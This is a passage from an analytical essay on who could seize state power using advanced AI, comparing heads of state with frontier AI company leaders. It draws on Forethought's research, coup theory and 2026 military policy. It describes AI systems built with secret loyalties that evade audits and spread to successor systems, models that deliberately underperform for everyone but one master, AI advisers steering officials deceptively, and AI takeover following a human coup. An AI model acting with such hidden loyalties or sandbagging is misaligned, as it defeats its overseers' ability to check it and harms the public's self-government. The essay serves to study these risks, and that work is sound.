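# AI company leaders and heads of state: who poses the greater risk of seizing power with AI?

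## What counts as a deliberate seizure of power with AI

A seizure of power is a deliberate move by a person or small group to gain control of a state, or control comparable to a state's, through illegitimate means and without effective checks on their power. In the past, this required many willing people, such as soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Advanced AI might do that work instead, and a small number of researchers now study who would be in a position to use it this way.

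The main study so far is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, from the AI strategy research institute Forethought. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials pose the greatest danger. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, released or not. A company leader is a chief executive, or anyone else with effective control of a company that builds such systems. "Head of state" here means whoever holds national executive power, including prime ministers and ruling-party leaders. Military officers matter too, but mostly because a company leader or head of state plotting to seize power would have to win them over or do without them.

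### Coups and backsliding

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson describes the usual division of coups into military and executive. In a military coup, members of the armed forces suddenly and illegally take power. Typically a senior general sends battalions to the important buildings, intimidates likely opponents and declares victory over the radio. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, a leader already in office takes over by removing the remaining checks on that office. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves legal powers into the executive. An executive coup rarely has a clear date. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. In backsliding, an elected leader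 gradually weakens democratic checks. This may end in an executive coup or stop well short of one.

Political scientists mostly use "coup" more narrowly. *A Coup At the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) collects thirteen scholarly definitions. In the oldest, from 1639, the French scholar Gabriel Naudé describes a coup as a bold act by a prince, outside the common law and supposedly for the general good. After the French Revolution, people began to use the word for acts against rulers as well, and scholars who saw soldiers topple governments in the 1960s and 1970s added the military to the definition. A widely used modern definition, by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, covers illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. Read literally, it excludes both heads of state and AI company leaders, so a broader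 term is needed here: a president cannot unseat himself, and a company leader is not inside the state apparatus.

A definition of the broader term has to cover the means used. In the same collection, Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba suggest sorting such events by whether the act removes a leader or keeps one in place, and by whether the means are at least ostensibly constitutional. The second distinction matters a great deal with AI. Forethought points out that planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system may break no law. Davidson read the US Constitution line by line and could not be confident that it forbids a robot army that simply obeys the president, though he thought such an army was plainly against its intent.

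So "illegitimate" must cover more than "illegal". It includes lawbreaking and force, but also deceiving the people whose consent an arrangement needs, and using lawful powers to disable the courts, elections or legislatures that could take those powers back. "Free of effective checks" means that nobody is left who can successfully refuse or remove the ruler.

### What falls outside the definition

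An AI takeover is a seizure of control by AI systems acting for their own goals, not a human's. It can follow a human seizure of power. A plotter might rely on AI that only appears to share his aims, and Forethought allows that such a coup could succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power from him.

Foreign conquest is also separate, since the conqueror already has a state and uses its strength against another. The distinction is not completely sharp, because a foreign government might tamper with a country's AI systems, and whoever seized power in the country with the most advanced AI might go on to dominate other countries.

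Influence can also grow lawfully, as when a company earns enormous sums and lobbies hard, or a party wins election after election. This is not a seizure of power as long as others can still outvote, regulate or dismiss the person concerned. But some of what someone plotting a seizure would do looks just the same, which makes a plot hard to detect early.

A deliberate seizure of power is hardest to distinguish from a concentration of power that nobody planned. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers-advice organisation, separates deliberate power grabs from economic forces and from the erosion of people's ability to understand events and act together. If automation made most workers economically irrelevant and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose its self-interested reason to serve its citizens, even if no one had plotted this.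 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies run internally, describes a similar case in which governments come to depend on a company's systems for critical operations. The primer calls this an "unintentional power seizure", but under the definition used here, it becomes a seizure only when someone sets out to exploit that dependence.

*PowerBench* (2026) credits Stead and Hobbs with another breakdown, which divides extreme concentration of power into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. A seizure is one way to acquire power. Intent matters because it changes what might help. The threat of punishment can deter a plotter, and an AI system that refuses to assist can stop one, but when power concentrates through economic drift, there is nobody to deter. That drift can still give someone the opportunity to seize power. Forethought suspects that many people would try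 for power only if it were within easy reach.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on many soldiers for military force, many officials for government action and a whole workforce for economic output. Forethought treats this as a natural distribution of power. Any of these people can refuse, stall, leak or strike. This checks rulers in autocracies as well as democracies, though no constitution lists it as a check.

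Davidson told AXRP about soldiers in Ghana who took power and then, facing widespread dissatisfaction, handed it back to a more democratic government. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else and could not run it without cooperation. Leaders who attempt an executive coup also need a coalition, so they need an ideology or at least a plausible excuse for each step, and brazen moves lose them supporters. Keeping support is even harder in the United States, where military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be.

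According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a regime can also hardly guarantee that its supporters will always stay loyal, and permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI.

### Singh's account: soldiers join the side they expect to win

If rulers need so many people, it is puzzling that small groups of soldiers ever seize power. The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation in *Seizing power* (2014), based on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's review of the book, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He rejects the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which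 the more popular side wins.

An officer who learns of a coup may face prison or execution if he backs the losing side, and his men may die for nothing. If he backs the winner, he probably keeps his post. His choice therefore depends less on his opinion of the government than on what he expects the other officers to do, and they are making the same guess about him. It is stable for everyone to obey the government or for everyone to obey the plotters, because in either case each officer expects the others to do the same. So an army may keep protecting a government it dislikes, or end up serving a junta that most of its members would never have chosen.

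Plotters have to shift all those expectations at once. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Plotters seize the main radio station and announce that the coup has succeeded and the senior generals support it. The claim has to be believable, so they also occupy a few important buildings. When nobody contradicts them, the silence is further evidence that the claim is true. In another method, which Davidson takes from the book, plotters gather the top commanders in a room, tell them that they have all already agreed, and wait for objections, which each man is afraid to be the first to raise.

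What officers say about themselves supports this well. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. His Soviet case also supports it. The junta of August 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's camp, but Yeltsin's people spread the belief that its troops were deserting. The junta was no longer sure that anyone would obey, so it called off its attack on the parliament.

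Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts the general theory but thinks it underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, the senior army leadership seemed divided over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor, whom both sides held to be divine, ordered it put down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took a television station, but the coup failed after President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. These are fair corrections, but they fit the theory fairly well. An emperor's command or a hostile crowd matters partly because every soldier knows the other soldiers have seen it too.

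### Ten per cent loyal, ninety per cent passive

The theory explains how a minority can win. In Davidson's version with human soldiers, also in the AXRP interview, a plotter has a tenth of the army. Those soldiers storm the key buildings and frighten the main commanders into silence. Most of the remaining soldiers may prefer the old government, but they don't know that the others do too, and asking is dangerous.

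Davidson then applies the argument to AI systems. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, had suggested that a coup would be harder if AI systems were about as diverse in their loyalties as people are. Davidson answered that it would be enough for 10% of the systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a chaotic constitutional crisis.

A plotter's chances depend on how much of an automated force will resist him, so the share loyal to him can be small if almost none will resist. Suppose he commands 1,000 of 10,000 machines, and the other 9,000 hold their positions whenever it is unclear who is lawfully in charge. He is outnumbered nine to one but meets no opposition in the capital. If 2,000 of the 9,000 were instead designed to actively defend the constitutional government, he would face a force twice the size of his own.

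When a coup depends on human soldiers, the nine-tenths who stay passive do so because of what they believe, and their beliefs can change within hours, as they did in Moscow and in Turkey. Machines can be set to stay passive. The plotter then has no bluff to maintain, and a president's appeal by telephone has no effect on a robot that will not act without an undisputed order. This is worrying because "when in doubt, do nothing" sounds like a cautious rule that a responsible engineer might choose. Forethought observes that a head of state might gain by stopping military AI from intervening, even without being able to make it attack.

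Obedient machines could also hinder a plotter if they reliably refused unlawful orders. They would be harder to intimidate than officers, and a false broadcast would not lead them to join a coup to protect their careers. In the coups Singh describes, thousands of people decide what to do during the crisis, each watching the others, whereas in an automated force a few people would decide beforehand whose orders the machines follow. In a partly automated army, the human soldiers would still have to guess what the others would do, and a column of robots outside the presidential palace would strongly suggest to them that the coup was succeeding.

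### Forethought's three risk factors

Forethought groups the ways in which AI raises the danger under three risk factors.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly puts one person's orders above law and institutional rules. An AI workforce could be built to obey, so a leader would not have to persuade, pay and retain human staff. Singular loyalty naturally suits a head of state, who can claim that government and military systems should follow the executive's commands.

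An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or institution but is built to serve someone else. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. One such system could pass its loyalty on to many later systems by helping to design them. Secret loyalty suits a company leader, who controls how the systems are developed but has no public claim on their obedience.

Exclusive access means that very few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else has. It can arise between projects, if one developer pulls far ahead, and within a project, if its leaders keep the best systems to themselves. If everyone had the same abilities, rivals could hold each other in check. A company leader is likely to have exclusive access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene in the development process to get it.

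These factors can reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI systems doing research inside a company could plant secret loyalties in other systems without any human employee knowing. Exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser could help a president find ways to get loyal systems into the army. A secretly loyal system could also deliberately perform badly for everyone except its master, giving its master exclusive access to its full abilities.

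Forethought describes two broad forms of AI-enabled coup. In one, someone uses military AI to seize power. This could happen because the AI's command structure favours one person, because the AI is secretly loyal to someone, because an attacker hacks it, or because a small group quickly and secretly builds its own force. In the other, AI assists conventional coups and democratic backsliding by improving political strategy and increasing control over information.

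All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. These systems would surpass top human experts, for a given amount of computing, in weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They would also control robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could likely afford to run millions or billions of copies, each perhaps doing as much thinking in a day as a human does in a month or even a year. Singular and secret loyalty, unlike exclusive access, also require governments and armies to deploy such systems. The skills need not all arrive together. Davidson told AXRP that he expected strategic planning to come later than coding or mathematics, where automatic feedback makes training easier.

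Forethought makes no strong assumptions about how many leading projects there are, whether the state is a democracy, or whether anyone has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

### Four hard cases

Forethought lists winning elections with strong majorities among the things that exclusive access to AI might make possible, alongside targeted disinformation and the quiet dismantling of checks. Only some of these are seizures of power. A president who wins repeated landslides with better AI advice than anyone else can get has not seized power if he campaigned lawfully and persuaded voters. The case changes if he uses his office to deny rivals comparable AI, or uses his majorities to capture the courts and the electoral commission. A practical test is whether he could still lose, at the next election or in court. This leaves a grey area, since superhuman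 persuasion might make losing impossible in practice while every institution stayed intact. The definition doesn't settle that case, and people who share every other premise could reasonably disagree about it.

In one possible case, a company leader becomes the real power behind an elected president. The closest detailed example is a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, in which a company called Apex AI supplies the security systems, data analytics and AI advisers for a council of officials and laboratory executives that oversees all American AI development. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, economic models generated by the council predict collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly but don't need to, because their systems steer each major decision towards what they want.

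This is a seizure of power, even though no one has used violence or removed anyone from office, because the executives gained control comparable to a state's by deceiving the people who were supposed to be deciding. An influential adviser would not have seized power if the president could dismiss the adviser and have someone else check the adviser's claims. It would also not be a seizure of power if a council had grown lazy and dependent without anyone steering it.

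The third case is an autocrat who only makes his existing rule permanent. Speaking of China on AXRP, Davidson first said that people would be less likely to call this a coup, then that it would be an executive coup, though one that might just cement the existing system. Until now, an autocrat has depended on generals, police and party colleagues, any of whom might one day remove him. Milan Svolik's definition of a coup, one of those Powell and colleagues list, is the forced removal of an authoritarian leader by such a regime insider. If the autocrat replaces these people with machines that obey only him, he removes the last effective check on his office, and that is an executive coup. Buying better surveillance cameras is not a coup, so long as the people around him could still act against him. Including this case greatly affects any comparison, because it makes every sitting autocrat a possible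 offender.

The last case is an appointed official. In a fictional scenario from Forethought, set in 2030, the US government moves all frontier AI development into Project Prometheus and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to run it. This makes Prometheus a centralised project, meaning a single national programme, run or directed by government, that replaces competing frontier developers. Reeves replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will weaponise his technology, and on the advice of an AI that only he can consult, he has a secret loyalty to himself built into all future systems. Security tests don't detect this, and the military fields drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to him. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head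 of state.

This is clearly a seizure of power, but it is hard to classify because Reeves runs no company and, until the final day, no country. Of all four, he best fits the academic definitions, as a member of the state apparatus who unseats a sitting executive. But he uses the methods of a company leader, controlling how AI is made and turning it against the government that relies on it. Audits for hidden loyalties, rival developers able to check his work, and colleagues with access to the same systems might have caught him, and the same safeguards would catch a company leader. His route to power therefore places him with the company leaders, although he owes his position to a government that had put every frontier developer in a single organization.

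## How a head of state could seize power: government and military AI that obeys one person

In Forethought's story of Project Prometheus, Dr. Reeves had to take over an army by stealth. A president already has the right to give that army orders. What he lacks is any assurance that soldiers and officials would obey an order to close the legislature or defy a court, and AI could give him that. The argument that this could end in a seizure of power has four premises:

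1. The armed forces and the civil service replace many of their people with AI.
2. The leader gets these systems to put his or her orders first.
3. The legislature, the courts and senior officials fail to prevent it.
4. Nobody is left whose refusal would matter.

They need not come true in this order. A leader who has already packed the courts will find it easier to demand AI that obeys him, and he can do a lot of damage before any robots are deployed.

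### How far automation has got

The United States is reorganising its forces to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would build and supply drones and robots for the whole military. The Pentagon rarely creates commands, and the last was Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Under a 30 November memo reported in Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), the Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command in initial operation by 1 October 2027.

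The Army ordered the creation of its own autonomous systems command the day after Hegseth's speech. By fiscal 2028 it wants autonomous artillery and rockets, combat vehicles, systems that clear minefields, resupply boats, and robots that work beside crewed vehicles, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

This is still far from a robot army. The Army is also adding drone and robotics specialists to its units, so for now automation is creating new jobs for soldiers as well as replacing some of them. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, but that figure includes strikes by drones that people operate remotely. Activists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) say that drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones,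 but not widely.

American rules allow much more. The governing policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It neither bans weapons that select and attack targets without an operator nor requires a "human in the loop", though many people believe otherwise. A former official whose office rewrote the directive explains this in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Senior officials must review some of these weapons two extra times, once before they enter the acquisition process and once before anyone uses them in the field, to check that they work and comply with US law.

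Pentagon officials nevertheless say that a human is always in the loop. If so, that is a matter of practice, which can change without anyone breaking a rule, and there are signs that it might. In April 2026 the Pentagon quietly revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and possibly "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In June Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but none seems to have become public by early December.

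International law is unlikely to fill the gap soon. On 21 November 2026 governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, without committing to make it binding. Experts will recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier 163 states had called for negotiations, but the conference works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result.

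Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would affect coups only indirectly. Its negotiators mainly worry about machines that kill without human control, whereas a coup depends on whose orders the machines follow at home. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help somewhat, since that person could refuse, but it would help less if the leader chose who that was.

There is less evidence about civilian government and office work. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial of AI for managing how documents are classified. This is clerical work, but it affects what the public is allowed to read. A system built to put the president first could hide an embarrassing file without a clerk's cooperation. The trial involves no such system. Overall, the armed forces have begun to replace people with AI but have not gone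 very far.

### The commander-in-chief argument

Forethought doesn't expect government AI to be slavishly loyal to its leaders by default. Military systems in particular would get a lot of scrutiny, and many people would press for them to follow the law. The danger is that a head of state could push for loyalty instead, and would have a respectable argument for doing so.

On AXRP, Davidson imagined a US president arguing that robot soldiers should follow the president's orders, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief and drones have never checked whether an order was legal before following it. In his scenario, the country is rushing to deploy military AI amid tensions with China. Filan thought the legal case was far from crazy and mentioned the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president personally controls the whole executive branch.

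The usual reply is that American military personnel owe their loyalty to the Constitution, which limits the president's control over them. But Davidson found that the Constitution's intent on this point is much clearer than its text, which makes no provision for machine soldiers. Filan pointed out that the Supreme Court tends to favor what a text says over what its writers intended, so an argument based on intent might well fail in that court.

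Drones never needed to check the law because their operators did. The Pentagon still holds that responsibility for lawful use lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", according to a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is reasonable for a tool with an operator, but if the operator is removed and the software stays the same, the legal check disappears without anyone having decided to abolish it. So the history of obedient drones doesn't justify making robot soldiers obedient too. If a machine takes over a soldier's job, someone has to decide what happens to the soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders.

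That duty is hard to build into a machine. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when different authorities disagree about the law, or when it lacks the context to judge an order. Commanders may not want machines to make such judgements at all. A leader could also use AI to craft a legal justification that the machines would accept. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots then obey illegal orders in some circumstances, even though no one has declared the president above the law.

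Current American policy doesn't clearly prevent a president from using military AI to seize power. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, requires military AI to operate lawfully and respect the chain of command. It defines that chain as the succession of people exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a generous reading, this excludes robots that would help a president dissolve Congress. But the memorandum doesn't specify who decides what is lawful if the president and the courts disagree, or whether a machine should ever refuse an order. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

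Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum does not call for systems that are loyal to Trump personally, but little in it would stop a future president who wanted such systems.

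It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable the military's AI or alter it without the government's knowledge. This is a sensible precaution against a company leader seizing power, but it also removes an outsider who might have refused to help a president do the same.

### Why it helps to act in the open

A head of state can publicly require AI systems to obey him, so he doesn't have to solve the technical problem of hiding their loyalty. Auditors looking for a concealed loyalty would find none, because the loyalty would be written into the requirements. The engineers would be fulfilling their contract and would have no secret to leak.

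The disadvantage is that his opponents can see what he is doing. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will prioritise his directives, with minimal checks on legality. The press protests and officials resign, but he pushes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure from him.

A leader like this has to win a political fight that a secret plotter can avoid, but he starts with some advantages. He can make an honest case for much of what he wants, because officials do sometimes obstruct elected governments and AI may well do their work faster and more cheaply. His opponents have to object before he has done anything plainly illegal, and Forethought expects that people could easily dismiss warnings of a coup as speculative. A war or a natural disaster would help him further, since the country would want the systems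 quickly and few people would want to argue about how the AI ranks conflicting orders.

It isn't always clear how much of this a legislature gets to decide. According to Vincent, Congress must authorise the Autonomous Warfare Command by law. But according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it using existing powers, as Trump did with Space Command, and need only notify Congress within 60 days. Even then, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation.

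The officials planning the command wrote in the November memo that if Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This means an executive can set up a lot before the legislature votes, though governments do this routinely and it isn't evidence of a plot. Congress could still cut off the money or, as a last resort, impeach the president, if enough members were willing.

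### Taking over without robots

A leader can also gain considerable power by using AI for government office work. Governments hold many legal powers that they rarely use in full because they lack the staff. Suppose a tax authority can thoroughly audit one business in fifty. With cheap AI labour it could audit all of them, find irregularities in a large share, and prosecute only the owners who give money to the opposition. Each case might be legally sound, which would make the selective prosecution hard to challenge in court. Surveillance would help identify which owners to target.

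Some of what a head of state would need to seize power with AI already exists in democracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, ranging from American licence-plate readers to China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system used in Xinjiang. The study found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. The researchers had expected these features to differ significantly between types of regime. Authorities centralised administrative data and used it for law enforcement and political punishment, while regulation had gaps and failed to deter misuse. Users also ignored procedures meant to keep humans in charge, which suggests that human oversight can't be relied on, because officials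 may approve whatever the system recommends.

The study shows that a leader in a democracy wouldn't have to invent these features. But it can't tell us how common they are in government AI generally, because the researchers chose only systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control that had enough public documentation in English.

AI could also help with strategy and propaganda. Executive coups usually involve a long struggle in which the leader sometimes loses to the institutions checking him. Davidson mentions that in Venezuela the leader's opponents even jailed him for a while. A leader with much better AI than his opponents could plan more carefully, find more loopholes and tailor his messages to particular voters. Davidson was surprised by a University of Zurich experiment in which AI posted arguments on a Reddit debating forum. As he remembered it, the AI was more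 persuasive than nearly all the human commenters. That is some evidence that AI could help with propaganda, but changing someone's mind on a forum is much easier than keeping a country's support for years.

Forethought combines these methods in one scenario. A head of state moves all frontier AI development into a new agency and gains sole access to its best systems. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages. He watches the population, brings selective lawsuits against opponents, and has his AI carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure. He blames a foreign power for the attack and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own, and nobody can effectively oppose him.

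Much of this resembles democratic backsliding without AI, except that fewer people have to take part. Today a faked foreign attack would need a team of hackers, any of whom might talk, and selective prosecutions need prosecutors willing to bring them. Forethought is especially worried about loyal AI replacing staff in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A president who can't persuade election officials to change a result might find it easier to get permission to automate their office.

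Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access to clever advice alone would be enough. A leader who couldn't use that advice to get loyal systems into the army might have to build a separate force, for instance through automated weapons factories disguised as a military research project, which would require far more from the AI. For the next few years, ordinary political pressure combined with loyal office systems seems the more plausible danger.

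### Ruling without anyone's cooperation

Seizing power takes fewer people than keeping it, because a new ruler still needs a whole country to keep working. So without the last premise, a seizure could succeed but might not last.

Davidson doesn't expect a president with a robot army to start by shooting people, because he would still benefit from looking legitimate. In Davidson's scenario, the president orders drones to clear protesters from the streets and send them home, which he couldn't have done before. He ignores a few more checks on his power and replaces staff who hesitate. Anyone who openly refuses loses their job or goes to jail. As each attempt to stop him fails, fewer people think it is worth trying. Forethought adds that he could eventually replace even his closest supporters.

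Some workers' refusals might matter for a long time. Robots need spare parts, software updates and electricity, and the people who provide them could have a lot of leverage, at least until AI did that work too. A leader would therefore have reason to automate these jobs early, which the workers would be wise to watch for.

The public could also lose influence for an economic reason, which Forethought compares to the resource curse. A government that depends on taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them productive and fairly content. Governments that get their money directly from oil or minerals need their citizens less and are often less accountable. Revenue from taxing AI companies could have the same effect. If machines did most of the work, a general strike would also do the leader very little harm, so citizens would have lost much of their power to resist before anyone attempted a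 coup.

The comparison with oil is limited, partly because the resource curse is only a tendency. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Oil also stays in the ground, while income from AI depends on customers and on the companies that sell to them. A president who gets most of his revenue from three companies depends less on taxpayers but more on those companies' chief executives. This weakens citizens, but whether it strengthens the president depends on how much control he has over the companies.

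### If armed forces automate slowly and only in part

Armies may not automate this quickly or completely. They have good reason to distrust new weapons that might fail or be hacked by an enemy, and Forethought agrees that they will be cautious. If most soldiers are still human in 2035, a president who orders an illegal attack on the legislature still has to worry that troops will refuse en masse, or deliberately carry out the order slowly as some South Korean troops did in 2024.

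Forethought's main answer is that a coup needs only part of the army, as long as the rest stays passive. Forethought also expects AI research to speed up military technology so much that cautious armies will fear being left behind.

Even machines with human operators reduce the number of people a plotter has to recruit. Suppose taking a capital requires 3,000 soldiers, and one operator can direct 50 machines that each do a soldier's work. The plotter then needs only 60 loyalists, who are much easier to find and post to the same unit than 3,000 would be.

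Automated advice could also help someone seize power. The software that combines sensor data and selects targets is itself part of an autonomous weapon, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues, so counting robots understates how far automation has gone. The Pentagon says it is building a network of AI agents to give commanders information faster. According to Singh, soldiers join the side they expect to win, so someone who controlled a widely used advice system could tell every officer at once that all the others had already joined the coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a group of senior officers does this by hacking and takes over with a force that is still mostly human.

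But the objection has some force, because it matters which jobs machines take over. Most of the machines the US Army wants by 2028 are for fighting another army. Rocket launchers and mine-clearing vehicles are of little use for arresting legislators or holding a television station without a massacre. In mixed units, human crews beside the machines could also see what was happening and perhaps switch them off. So slow automation would make a coup carried out mainly by robots unlikely for some years, and it would give legislatures time to decide how military AI should handle unlawful orders. It offers much less protection against selective prosecution and surveillance, which rely on office software that governments may adopt sooner and with less controversy.

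### Where autocrats start from

In China and Russia, the third premise is already largely true. No independent court or legislature constrains the leader, and the security services watch the public closely. There would also be little public debate about whose orders government AI should follow.

An autocrat still depends on the people around him. In their review of earlier research, Sania and colleagues describe rulers who must keep elites satisfied while repressing everyone else, and who often share power with those elites. Armed men are a particular danger because they can turn on the ruler. In 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a mercenary force that had fought for Russia, marched it towards Moscow before giving up. Surveillance of citizens does little to prevent this kind of threat. AI soldiers and police that can't mutiny would remove it, and replacing human forces with them is most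 of what an autocrat has left to do to seize full power.

But the elites can work this out too. A general who helps replace his troops with machines that obey only the leader gives up the main reason the leader has to treat him well. He can't object in a newspaper, as an American senator could, but he may be able to object in other ways. In China, the army formally belongs to the Communist Party, not to the party's leader. AI that was loyal to the party would still leave open who speaks for the party, and senior members would have strong reasons to keep that question open. The decisive step for a Chinese leader would be to make the machines obey him instead of the party, and outsiders might never see it happen.

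An autocrat therefore has fewer steps left than a democratic leader, but he must take them against colleagues who are well placed to remove him. He would also gain less power by succeeding, since he already has so much. The consequences for other countries depend partly on where the best AI is. Forethought fears that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could lead to domination of the rest. It took that country to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later. A Russian leader is less likely to be in that position. But a ruler could make himself impossible to remove at home with less advanced AI, as long as the machines are good enough to police his cities and guard his palace, and a supplier is willing to build them to his orders.

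## How a company leader could seize power: exclusive access and secret loyalty

A president who wants AI soldiers that obey only him needs someone else to build them. The head of a frontier AI company can build them, but he has no authority over an army, a ministry or anyone else outside his company.

A company leader would have to turn a technical advantage into control of a state. His company would need to get far ahead of its rivals, and he would need personal command of AI that other people can't use or inspect. He could then use it against the state by making AI systems that the state adopts secretly loyal to him, building up his own industry and robots, or becoming the real power behind an elected leader.

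### Getting far ahead of the other companies

If several companies have equally good AI, each can check the others' work, and a government that distrusts one can buy from another. That is roughly the situation in late 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier.

Forethought expected the field to narrow. By April 2025 only these three companies had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, and one estimate was that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A company that got ahead might stay there by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. But the same three companies still lead twenty months later, so rising costs have kept the field small but haven't reduced it to one company.

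The automation of AI research is a better reason to expect a runaway lead. Suppose one company is four months ahead of the next. At an ordinary pace, the second company reaches the leader's present position in four months, and the gap stays small. But if AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast during those months, the leader will have made forty months of ordinary progress by the time the second company reaches that position.

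*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the companies disclose about how much of their work AI does. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share of its research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while people supervise and approve the result. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.

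Claude has also improved at deciding what to do next in a research project, which is harder to automate than writing code. In an internal Anthropic experiment, it matched a human researcher's judgement at difficult moments 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a separate demonstration, nine Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap on an open-ended safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But this was a single problem, and Anthropic chose to publish the result.

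Code output can grow faster than research progress. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic also wrote in *When AI builds itself* that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

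At double speed, a four-month lead would amount to eight months of ordinary progress, which is uncomfortable but hardly decisive. But the companies expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028, and the speed-up could then be much larger. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says it is more likely than not that one company will then pull ahead of all the others.

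Whether one company gains a decisive lead depends on when each company automates its research, as well as how fast the research then goes. If three companies automate within weeks of each other, all three accelerate and the gaps between them may stay modest. A decisive lead is more likely if one company automates half a year early and keeps its methods secret. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have been automating at the same time, which is mild evidence against one company pulling far ahead. The evidence is only mild because outsiders mostly compare released models, and the companies have better unreleased ones.

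### Commanding AI that nobody else can use or inspect

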